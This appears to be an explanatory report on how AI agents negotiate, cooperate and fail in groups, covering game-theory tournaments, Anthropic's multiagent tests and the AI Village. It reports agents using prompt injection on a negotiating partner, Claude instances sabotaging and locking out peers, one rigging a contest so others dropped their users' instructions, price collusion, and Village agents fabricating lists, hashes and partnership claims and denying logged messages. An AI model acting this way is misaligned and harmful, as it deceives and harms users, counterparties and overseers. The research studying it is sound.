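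The seller model that captured the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. It opened far above cost and then lowered its price in measured steps, which revealed how much each buyer would pay. As a buyer, the most accommodating model captured the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals. Agreeing quickly may be pleasant in an assistant, but it loses money when a model bargains as an agent.

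The opening price can matter more than understanding the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that learned their partner's preferences described them accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They gave the partner what it valued without asking for enough in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. The ruby negotiations fit this pattern, since Opus opened $20 higher than Haiku and never had to concede.

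Training can change these habits without making a model larger. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against a stronger model recovered the lost deals but reduced their share of the surplus. So size need not be the whole explanation for the gap between Opus and Haiku. Leading models may already bargain as well as many trained people. *PieArena* (2026), which set them against each other in business-school cases, claims MBA-level performance in its title.

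An agent can also gain by attacking its partner instead of bargaining. In one negotiation from Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, an agent tried to extract private information using prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Walsh reports that the tactic can be highly effective between AI agents. Better bargaining skills would not protect a user whose agent gives away its limit, nor would they stop sellers' agents from keeping prices high together.

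According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is working on norms for negotiation between models and has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping an outcome fair. It is weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious the agent should be of its partner. The company has also considered having users supply a signed document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

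## Cooperation and conflict in games and shared work

When two agents haggle over a bicycle, one side's gain is the other's loss. In many other dealings, both sides gain if they cooperate, though each could gain more by taking advantage of the other. Researchers have tested how models handle this in simple games and, more recently, in software projects with dozens of agents. Some experiments put different models into the same game. Others, including Anthropic's, compared groups that each contained copies of a single model, so they can't show how a new Claude would treat an older one or a competitor's model.

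### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the usual payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever B does, A scores more by defecting (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same is true for B. If both reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

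Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player can punish a defector later. Suppose the game has a probability $p$ of ending after each round, so that it lasts $1/p$ rounds on average, and that B cooperates until A defects and then defects for good. A can expect $3/p$ points from always cooperating. If A always defects, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or $4+1/p$ in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

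$$\frac{3}{p} \ge 4+\frac{1}{p},$$

which means when $p$ is at most one half.

### Tournaments between rival models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with these payoffs. The first six began with 24 agents: two copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten hand-written strategies. One of these was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Every agent played every other. Before each move, a model received the rules, the chance of the match ending and the history with its current opponent, and had to explain its choice. Copies of high-scoring strategies then replaced copies of low-scoring ones, and the surviving strategies played again, for five phases in all.

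The seventh tournament started with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, plus copies of a random player and of a program that guesses its opponent's strategy. The table shows how often each developer's model cooperated.

| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
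| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| The same, with a random player put back each phase | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| All three developers | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, which was the calculated best strategy. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than it had in longer matches and was eliminated after two phases. About three quarters of the moves in that tournament were opening moves, so the two cooperation rates mostly reflect how each model plays against a new opponent. By the end, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a program that also opens by defecting held the rest. In nearly every match, each side then scored 1 point a move, much less than both would have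 scored by cooperating.

The seventh tournament gives the clearest comparison of the three models' styles. This table shows how often each model cooperated after each possible result of the previous round.

| Previous round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.2% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Only the opponent defected | 9.1% | 47.3% | 62.6% |
| Only the model defected | 15.9% | 32.3% | 64.7% |
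| Both defected | 15.1% | 16.3% | 39.7% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as strategically ruthless, OpenAI's models as highly cooperative and Claude as the most forgiving. "Ruthless" seems too strong for long matches, since Gemini almost never broke off mutual cooperation. It differed mainly in what it did after either player defected. Claude's forgiveness did it little harm here, as it finished with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for GPT-4o mini.

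Most of Gemini's opponents in this tournament cooperated, which is enough to explain why Gemini became more cooperative. The researchers suggest that it did so because it detected that its opponents were not simple programs, but the prompt did not identify them.

These profiles are also fairly weak evidence about the developers. The models are small and old, each tournament ran once, and Claude never faced the 75% condition. In the first six tournaments, each model started with 23 opponents, only two of them from the rival developer, so the results mostly describe play against hand-written programs.

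### The donor game

An earlier experiment produced a different ranking, with Claude first and OpenAI's model last. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) compared groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each group had 12 copies of one model, so different models never interacted.

Each agent in this donor game starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the software pairs the agents and makes one of each pair the donor. The recipient gets twice whatever the donor gives up. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so a gift pays off only if later donors reward generosity. To make that possible, each donor sees what the recipient last gave, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. If nobody gives anything, everyone ends with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, the average is 15 after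 the first round and then doubles each round, reaching

$$15\times 2^{11}=30{,}720.$$

After each game, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten batches. Average wealth rose over the batches for Claude, barely changed for Gemini and fell in all five GPT-4o runs. However, only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. Agents in those three began by giving 50% to 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may need a minimum level of early generosity. That is plausible, but even if early generosity had no effect, the three most generous of five runs would be the three successes one time in ten.

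It is also unclear whether the generous Claude agents prospered because their groups rewarded them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the design can't rule out a bias in how new agents write strategies. If Claude tends to make any strategy it reads a little more generous, giving would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Choosing them at random in some runs would be a good test.

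In a second version, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Claude groups did somewhat better with this option but used it in only 0.06% of encounters. If the improvement was real, it came more from the threat of punishment than from its use. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

### Strategies written by newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the donor game on current models. The closest newer work, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), returns to the prisoner's dilemma. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and turned them into code. Simulated groups of 12 then played until one of the three attitudes had taken over. Each group used strategies from a single model, so this study also compares models without mixing them.

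Each model was tested with three styles of prompt, giving 12 cases in total. When all three attitudes were equally common at the start, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of the 12 cases. GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest rate of cooperative victories, 70%, whereas OpenAI came last in the donor game. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of aggressive victories, 77%, but only when aggressive agents began as the majority and the software sometimes flipped a player's move.

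This resembles the contrast Payne and Alloui-Cros found, but it may reflect a model's ability to write aggressive strategies more than its tendency to cooperate. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones, so they would have died out regardless of that tendency. Under the same prompt, aggressive strategies won most often in Gemini 3.1 Pro's evenly split groups (14%, against about 2% for the other models), yet Gemini's "aggressive" strategies cooperated with one another 41% of the time.

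One of the few direct comparisons found only small differences between generations. With the plainest prompt, aggressive strategies won 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar reports, however, that *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found worse outcomes for society with newer models. That study used far larger groups and a different way of passing on strategies, so the two results may not conflict. *Not a Monolith* (2026) extends the method to Chinese models and also finds cooperation ahead, though results differ markedly between labs.

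### Three copies with conflicting instructions

Games with fixed payoffs leave out much of what agents do at work, such as discovering that someone else is changing the same program. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test in which three instances of one Claude model each had four hours to rewrite the same running program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

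Every model tested soon took the interference for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the others. Instances shut down one another's work, disguised their own programs and sometimes locked the others out of the machine. Some runs ended when one instance had taken control by force, and others when all but one gave up. In runs that reached a truce, all three instances agreed on a way out, and often they cleaned up the damage, explained their conflicting orders and asked for a human to decide. One instance of Opus 4.8 admitted that it had "behaved badly" while its peers had acted with integrity.

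Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is the best evidence that generation matters, since both belong to the same line. Opus 4.6 left dozens of runs unresolved, while Opus 4.8 usually settled within two hours. Mythos 5 differs from the Opus models in size as well as generation.

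The 98% refers only to how the runs ended, and many were hostile before that. Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. Some truces were also not entirely even-handed. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The instance working in Rust, a fast language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour it. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

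Anthropic doesn't explain what changed between the models. A LessWrong post with the same title as the study, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, notes that it is unclear whether the truces emerged on their own or because Anthropic trained for cooperation. Either way, a truce needs three willing parties, and here all three had the same inclinations. Replacing one Mythos 5 instance with Opus 4.6 would show whether Mythos 5 can make peace with a model that rarely seeks it.

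### Dividing the work

Agents cooperate more easily when the work splits into independent parts. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. Copies of Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Agents working alone in assigned parts of the code found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside those parts, and within them the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but those 12 are more than half of what the lone agents found.

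Building one program together was harder. Groups of 10 to 80 copies had 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game, again with a forum and a shared store of code. To change the shared code, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that someone has to merge into the main version. With 80 agents, copies of Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and copies of Opus 4.6 opened 980. The agents merged few of these requests because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them.

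Newer models merged most of theirs. To see how, Anthropic measured how much agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share $p_f$ of file $f$, its code-sharing score is

$$\frac{\sum_f p_f(1-p_f)}{\sum_f p_f}.$$

An agent scores 0 if it wrote every line of its files, and 0.18 if it wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had low scores, so they avoided conflict mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes.

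Human programmers also divide up work to stay out of each other's way, so keeping to separate files isn't necessarily a failure. A high merge rate doesn't guarantee good work, since all the games were bad, with baffling controls and speeds no person could play at. Prompts that assigned roles or appointed a chief executive made little difference.

### The same choice at the same time

In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents started by creating a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic saw similar uniformity elsewhere. Agents free to write any short story repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, copies settled on the same strategy and all defected at once. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they all flooded it with requests, and in one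 run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

Copies can also agree on something that harms others. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round three. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings, which Anthropic also calls collusion. But fierce competition between sellers with equal costs would also produce identical prices, so we need to know how far prices stayed above cost to tell the two apart. Anthropic doesn't report that for the version without a channel.

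Similarity can be useful or harmful depending on what the task rewards. Suppose a model asked to name a city says Paris 80% of the time, and Tokyo and Rome 10% each. In general, two copies that choose answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2,$$

which here is 66%. If its partner prefers Tokyo just as strongly, the two agree only 17% of the time. The copies do better if they have to match, and the mixed pair does better if they have to differ.

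*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 301 people and 16 models. They were asked to name a city, a colour, a flower and so on, and were offered a reward for matching another player, a reward for differing, or neither. The table shows how often pairs gave the same answer.

| Pair | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
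|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues collected answers separately from models that never exchanged messages, then compared them, so the last row shows how alike different models are without any influence between them. In the naming games, by contrast, agents came to agree by meeting repeatedly.

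The models tried to differ, and many explained that they should choose something obscure, but copies tended to choose the same obscure thing. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time, so the models were capable of differing more often. Telling the models that the other player was an exact copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points, a much smaller effect than some of the mirror experiments suggested.

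Stronger models may be overcoming the problem in simple cases. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a single game against copies of themselves, without communication. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the standard baseline for independent players in nearly every two-player game. Several smaller models beat it in games that rewarded matching choices but came close to the worst possible result in games that required different choices. However, the prompts seem to have labelled the copies Player 1 and Player 2, and a strong model could use those labels to decide which copy takes which option.

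Groups of agents can also fail to share facts. Anthropic gave groups of four copies of the same model a choice between two options. The facts given to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the better one. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, which is worse than chance, although a single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases.

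A small experiment with mixed groups shows most directly how similarity can cancel out a better model's advantage. In the minority game, every player picks one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side gain a point while the others lose one. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play it for 100 rounds, varying how many were Gemini 3.1 Pro and how many were the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These are the average points per round after the first 50.

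| Copies of Pro | Pro | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

Scores are negative because the losing side is always larger. Eleven players choosing sides by coin toss would lose about 0.25 each, so Flash-Lite alone did no better than chance and Pro alone did worse. A single copy of Pro may have had an advantage, though with three runs that could be luck. Six copies of Pro did clearly worse than the Flash-Lite agents around them. If all six choose the same side, they are a majority of the 11 and lose whatever the others do.

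That would happen to six copies of any model if they chose alike, so the loss is weak evidence about Pro's ability. Chong and colleagues tried to break the pattern by giving every agent a private random number each round, which it could use to vary its choice. Pro's choices became less alike in groups with two or six copies, but its advantage did not return, and few of its choices followed the number.

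## Models from several developers working together for months

Models from several developers have shared group chats for months, while Anthropic's groups of copies worked together for hours. An early example was Act I, a Discord chat server where models and people talked freely in 2024. Participants reported that Claude 3 Opus steadied a bot based on Meta's Llama when the bot became unstable.

The record of Act I is thin and consists mostly of material that participants chose to share. Nobody seems to have counted how often Opus offered such help or how often it worked. People in the channel may have calmed the bot themselves, or it may have recovered on its own.

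The AI Village is much more fully documented. AI Digest, a charity project that tracks what AI systems can do, started the Village in April 2025 with four agents and has run it every weekday since.

### How the Village works

Each agent is one instance of a model with its own Linux computer and email account, and access to the internet and the group chat. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the goal, the available tools, the agent's memory and recent chat. The model chooses one action, such as a click or a chat message. The scaffold carries it out, then sends a new prompt.

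A few hours of this would produce more text than a model can take in at once. So after about 40 actions, the agent writes down whatever it chooses to keep, and the scaffold adds this to its memory and clears the rest. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, so most of an agent's information about last month comes from its own summaries of earlier summaries.

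Between April and December 2025, the organisers set 16 goals and hosted 19 models: eight from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, two from Google, and one each from xAI and DeepSeek. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* divides the period into three stages.

| Months | Agents | Hours a day | Viewers in the chat | Some of the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 4 | 2 | Yes, until partway through the merchandise goal | Raise money for charity, hold an event, sell merchandise |
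| July–September | 7 | 3 | No | Play games, debate, run an experiment, give each other therapy |
| October–December | 10 | 4–5 | No | Reduce poverty, write newsletters, play chess |

The agents achieved some of this. They raised about $2,000 for charity, and one newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week. They also recruited 39 people for an experiment, but mistakenly left out a control condition.

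### The list of 93 people

In May 2025, the agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Four agents did most of the work: OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 was supposed to find a venue, but it sent only one email to a venue in 26 days. It also made up a budget and a phone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue before discovering that it cost $7,500, which the agents did not have.

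According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file, so it made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. An agent that searched for the list could find a file with the right name and conclude the contents had gone missing.

All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline written by a Claude model, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, so these reports implied that o3 had access to the files.

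Viewers could still write in the chat, and several told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Five days before the event, Binksmith told them that they had not lost any sign-ups, and that one of them had probably hallucinated this "and then you all recorded it to your memory". Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox but found only the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 added some local media outlets before the agents gave up. On 18 June, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco to hear the story.

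Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours to the list. That equals four days of working time, or about a sixth of the time the agents had for the whole goal.

Tekofsky attributes the spread of the false belief to sycophantic agreement. AI Digest's *o3* has figures from the model's whole stay in the Village that support this. Other agents agreed to 96% of o3's 192 requests and followed through on 71%. But o3 also agreed to all 51 requests it received and followed through on 82%, so agreeing to requests seems to have been normal in the Village, and the figures don't suggest that o3 was unusually persuasive.

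Agreeableness alone does not explain why the belief survived correction, since agreeable agents might also have agreed with the viewers. The belief probably lasted because the agents had memory. An agent that doubted its own notes could ask the others, who all had notes about the list. Their agreement looked like independent confirmation, although every note went back to o3. Each agent also carried the list into its next session, whereas influence between two debating partners could end with the conversation.

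o3 probably did not plan any of this. Tekofsky describes its habit of filling gaps with plausible placeholder data and then forgetting that the data was fake. The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so. A summary can leave out an intention, so the true number may be higher.

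The organisers kept o3 in the Village for another five months. During that time, it made up merchandise sales and neglected assigned goals for weeks at a time to work on spreadsheets. The organisers retired it at the end of November 2025 because it had repeatedly spread false information.

### A missing file that existed

The agents were sometimes right about missing files. While planning the Global Data Mosaic project, they lost a spreadsheet called the Environment Matrix and asked the staff for help. The staff couldn't find it and assumed the agents had imagined another document. The agents thought the staff were gaslighting them. Tekofsky explains in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that the file existed, but o3 had forgotten to name it.

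*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an essay by Kozobarich in the magazine Asterisk, tells what seems to be the same story differently. In this version, the agents hallucinated a document, spent a day looking for it and rejected the humans' correction. The essay treats this as a warning that agents may trust their collective memory over people. If it was the same document, the agents remembered correctly and the staff were mistaken to correct them. The staff's mistake was understandable after the mailing list, but it shows that human correction is not a perfect test of what a group remembers.

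### Gemini's broken computer

In the merchandise competition of summer 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these failures as software bugs. Tekofsky points out that an agent with 37 supposed bugs in its memory will expect the next misclick to be another bug, and that a human's correction adds only one line of evidence against this. Gemini eventually published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The staff fixed its computer and encouraged it until it resumed work.

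Other agents then began to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who watched the project for many hours as outside viewers, describe this in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. Gemini once led a week of debugging in which the agents "documented" 26 bugs. The Claude agents, usually the steadiest in the group, gradually adopted Gemini's technical names for these problems and stopped attempting tasks they could have done.

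In December 2025 Binksmith explained that most of the bugs were user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and wrote that the correction had invalidated its whole framework. Gemini 3 Pro sensibly asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. They could not be reproduced, but in its memory Gemini 3 Pro credited its own investigation and left out Binksmith's explanation.

Kozobarich and Horwitz say their account is far from rigorous. They also suspect that the reasoning the website shows for the Gemini models is a summary by a smaller model. The summariser might therefore have added some of the contempt they saw there, such as calling rivals "smug bastards" while congratulating them in the chat.

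Gemini 2.5 Pro's change of mind did not last. By June 2026 it had gone from blaming bugs to blaming a "hostile, intelligent adversary", and the organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how some told Gemini that it was imagining the attack, while others urged it not to dismantle its firewall. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the agents were crowding Gemini and proposed that they wait.

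The agents also asked for evidence. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, another timeline written by a model, reports that the agents had Gemini run a basic connection test and simulate installing some software. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew its theory. The organisers say the whole recovery took nine minutes. A week later, Gemini still had the correction in its memory and was accepting goals again, but it was no better at them and now blamed bugs instead of an adversary.

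It is unclear why this worked. Gemini had run the tests on its own computer, which may have convinced it more than being told it was wrong, but many other agents had told it the same thing. A week is also too short to show that the belief was gone, since it had come back in a new form within about six months of Binksmith's correction.

Fifteen agents joined the rescue, and several typed into Gemini's computer at once, producing garbled commands such as "2kdir". Claude Opus 4.7 had to ask everyone except one designated agent to stop.

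### Where company helped

The clearest benefit came from a competition to complete as many video games as possible in a week. Agents announced which games they were beating, others switched to those games, and the copiers finished with higher totals than they would have reached alone. When the organisers repeated the task without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it tried. Few Village findings have a comparison like this. Tekofsky counts the copying as a failure of the competition, since the scores no longer reflected each agent's own choices, but it would be useful in a group with a common goal.

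In another week, the agents had to act as each other's therapists. They agreed on "nudges", short reminders to break out of a loop or to check where a bug came from. o3 said it tended to blame outside bugs instead of questioning its own approach, and asked its teammates to prompt it with "Ground-truth check—can anyone else reproduce this, or is it just me?" Nobody measured whether the nudges worked, and the organisers still had to remove o3 for spreading false information.

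Agents can also make up for each other's missing abilities. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works through typed commands and sometimes asks other agents to handle tasks that need a screen. These arrangements fail if the other agent doesn't do its part. AI Digest reports that, for one project, DeepSeek built a program that would start as soon as GPT-5 posted a link, but GPT-5 never posted it.

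To measure the benefit of working as a group, the organisers gave a few of the Village's goals to single agents working alone. Each was typically about as effective as the whole Village. This is a rough judgement, since Tekofsky gives no figures, but it is striking for a group that grew to ten agents. Copying and shared skills may have helped the group, but the hours lost to imaginary lists and bugs may have cancelled out the benefit. Coordination had drawbacks in Anthropic's groups of copies too.

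### What newer models changed

By late 2025, the Village had fewer problems of the kind o3 caused. GPT-5.2 did not invent phones or budgets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing distress. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made eight. These comparisons are fairer than ones between spring and winter because both agents worked under the same conditions, but they measure pace more than quality. The only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that used the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves.

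Newer models also spread false claims, sometimes to people outside the Village. While working on goals about poverty and game development, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of their game. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

Kozobarich traces one of these claims to its source. The agents had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International. Heifer sent a polite rejection, which may have been automatic. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and wrote in memory that all later messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were claiming that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

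As with the mailing list, an error entered the agents' memories and grew. But this claim began with a real email, and each step exaggerated the one before. Someone would have had to read the email to find the problem, not just check that it existed.

Agents that joined later sometimes corrected the group. For almost a year, the agents had believed that only administrators could turn on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found that whoever created a project could do it. According to AI Digest, Opus then spent hours removing the mistake from 18 files of the Village's handbook. Opus had written the handbook only the day before, so it had picked up the group's false belief almost immediately.

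The organisers now usually split the chat into two rooms. The most capable model from each leading developer and the best open-source model go into "#best", and the others go into "#rest". One purpose is to see how the strongest models interact without their predecessors distracting them. The split makes it easier to compare the rooms, but a model's developer, generation and size all affect which room it enters.

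Comparing a second fundraiser with the first may reveal little about the models. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that newer agents collected $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total, despite producing several websites and a promotional video. Viewers could no longer chat with the agents, and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also directed most of their publicity at other AIs. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

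Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days of the fundraiser and, like the others, was soon spamming message boards for agents and then waiting. Tekofsky suggests that it picked up the group's bad habits. That fits with agents copying each other's games, but Kimi might have behaved the same way alone.

### Records that nobody reads

By mid-2026 the Village had 27 agents running eight hours a day, and its agents had written a great deal about it. The handbook grew to 46 sections and about 16,500 lines on its first day. In its first two days, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on the problems of AI groups, and in one of them it wrote that the Village needed a synthesis more than another essay.

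Kozobarich found that agents rarely return to this material. They write guides for newcomers without telling them that the guides exist, and they record lessons that they later have to learn again. Agents can also query a search tool that reads old chat transcripts, so lack of access is not the main obstacle. An agent searches only if it suspects that it is missing something, and a newcomer has even less reason to look because it doesn't know what the group has already tried. Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own guide to the first day soon after it arrived.

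Shortening memories can also make claims sound more certain. Claude Opus 4.5 described the process: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." For example, an agent may first note that it probably fixed a problem but could not check one case. After several rewrites, only "fixed" may remain, and the agent has no way of knowing it had been unsure.

The agents can keep good records when that is the task, though the records help only if someone consults them. About a dozen agents spent most of a working day expanding a shared log of Village history from 276 events to 487. Each reserved a range of entry numbers in the chat before adding to the file, which avoided most conflicts.

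### Trouble stopping

The Global Data Mosaic began as a proposal for an artwork visible from space. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a more practical scavenger hunt instead. Within five minutes, the agents had added time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. They praised each other's ideas as "brilliant", and o3 started on a flowchart. Kozobarich notes that each addition made sense given the previous one, since a worldwide hunt needs locations, and locations need a way to track them.

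This resembles the compounding seen when two models talk freely, except that plans grow instead of spiritual language. The agents also had trouble staying quiet. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* describes how that agent would promise to be silent, break the promise within a minute and then narrate it, sending hundreds of messages like "I'll wait quietly". Gemini 2.5 Pro did much the same and sent more than 43,000 messages in all, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

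The software contributes less to the problem here than in the simple relay between two models, because agents in the Village can choose to wait or pause. GPT-4o paused itself for such long periods in 2025 that the organisers replaced it. But the software keeps prompting an active agent for its next action, and the agent may judge a message more useful than waiting.

Some agents stop too early. After a run of short sessions with technical faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. The problem may come from goals like "reduce global poverty", which have no clear finish, so a more capable model would not necessarily know when it had done enough.

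### A denial and an unpaid loan

The mailing list became part of the group's memory without any evidence. In a game the agents were building in 2026, by contrast, the group abandoned a true record. Each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the code. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine update that it had rolled a one. When Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet denied having said it.

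Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs. Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents then failed to find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information. The agents gave more weight to Sonnet's confident denial than to a log that any of them could have checked. Sonnet had a reason to lie, since the game rewarded saboteurs who avoided detection, but it may really have lost track of what it had posted.

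A later incident, in August 2026, involved real people and play money. Opus 4.6 owed about 5,000 mana, the currency of the prediction market Manifold, and had tied up its balance in bets on tennis. Opus 4.5 passed messages between Opus 4.6 and the market's users. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was responsible for the agents' well-being. The sequence below comes from *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, an account by the pseudonymous viewer floomf2653 that links to the recordings.

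| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, 11:51 | Opus 4.6 considers selling its bets at a loss to meet the deadline |
| 13:55 | Someone breaks into its account and sends away most of its mana |
| 14:24 | A user asks, through Opus 4.5, for the rest; Opus 4.6 declines to act on a relayed message |
| 15:24 | GLM-5.2 warns the chat of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" |
| 15:57 | Opus 4.6 changes "IGNORE ALL SPAM" in its memory to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
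| 7 August, 12:07 | Opus 4.6 says it will not repay, even if someone gives it the full amount |

The viewer argues that GLM-5.2's warning led Opus 4.6 to see repayment as giving in to coercion rather than as an honest act. The order of events fits, and the new memory entry is worded much like the warning. But Opus 4.6 had refused one request an hour earlier, and the break-in gave it good reason to be careful. When it finally refused to repay, it said that paying would wipe out its balance and contradict its assigned goal. That goal might have led to the same decision without GLM-5.2.

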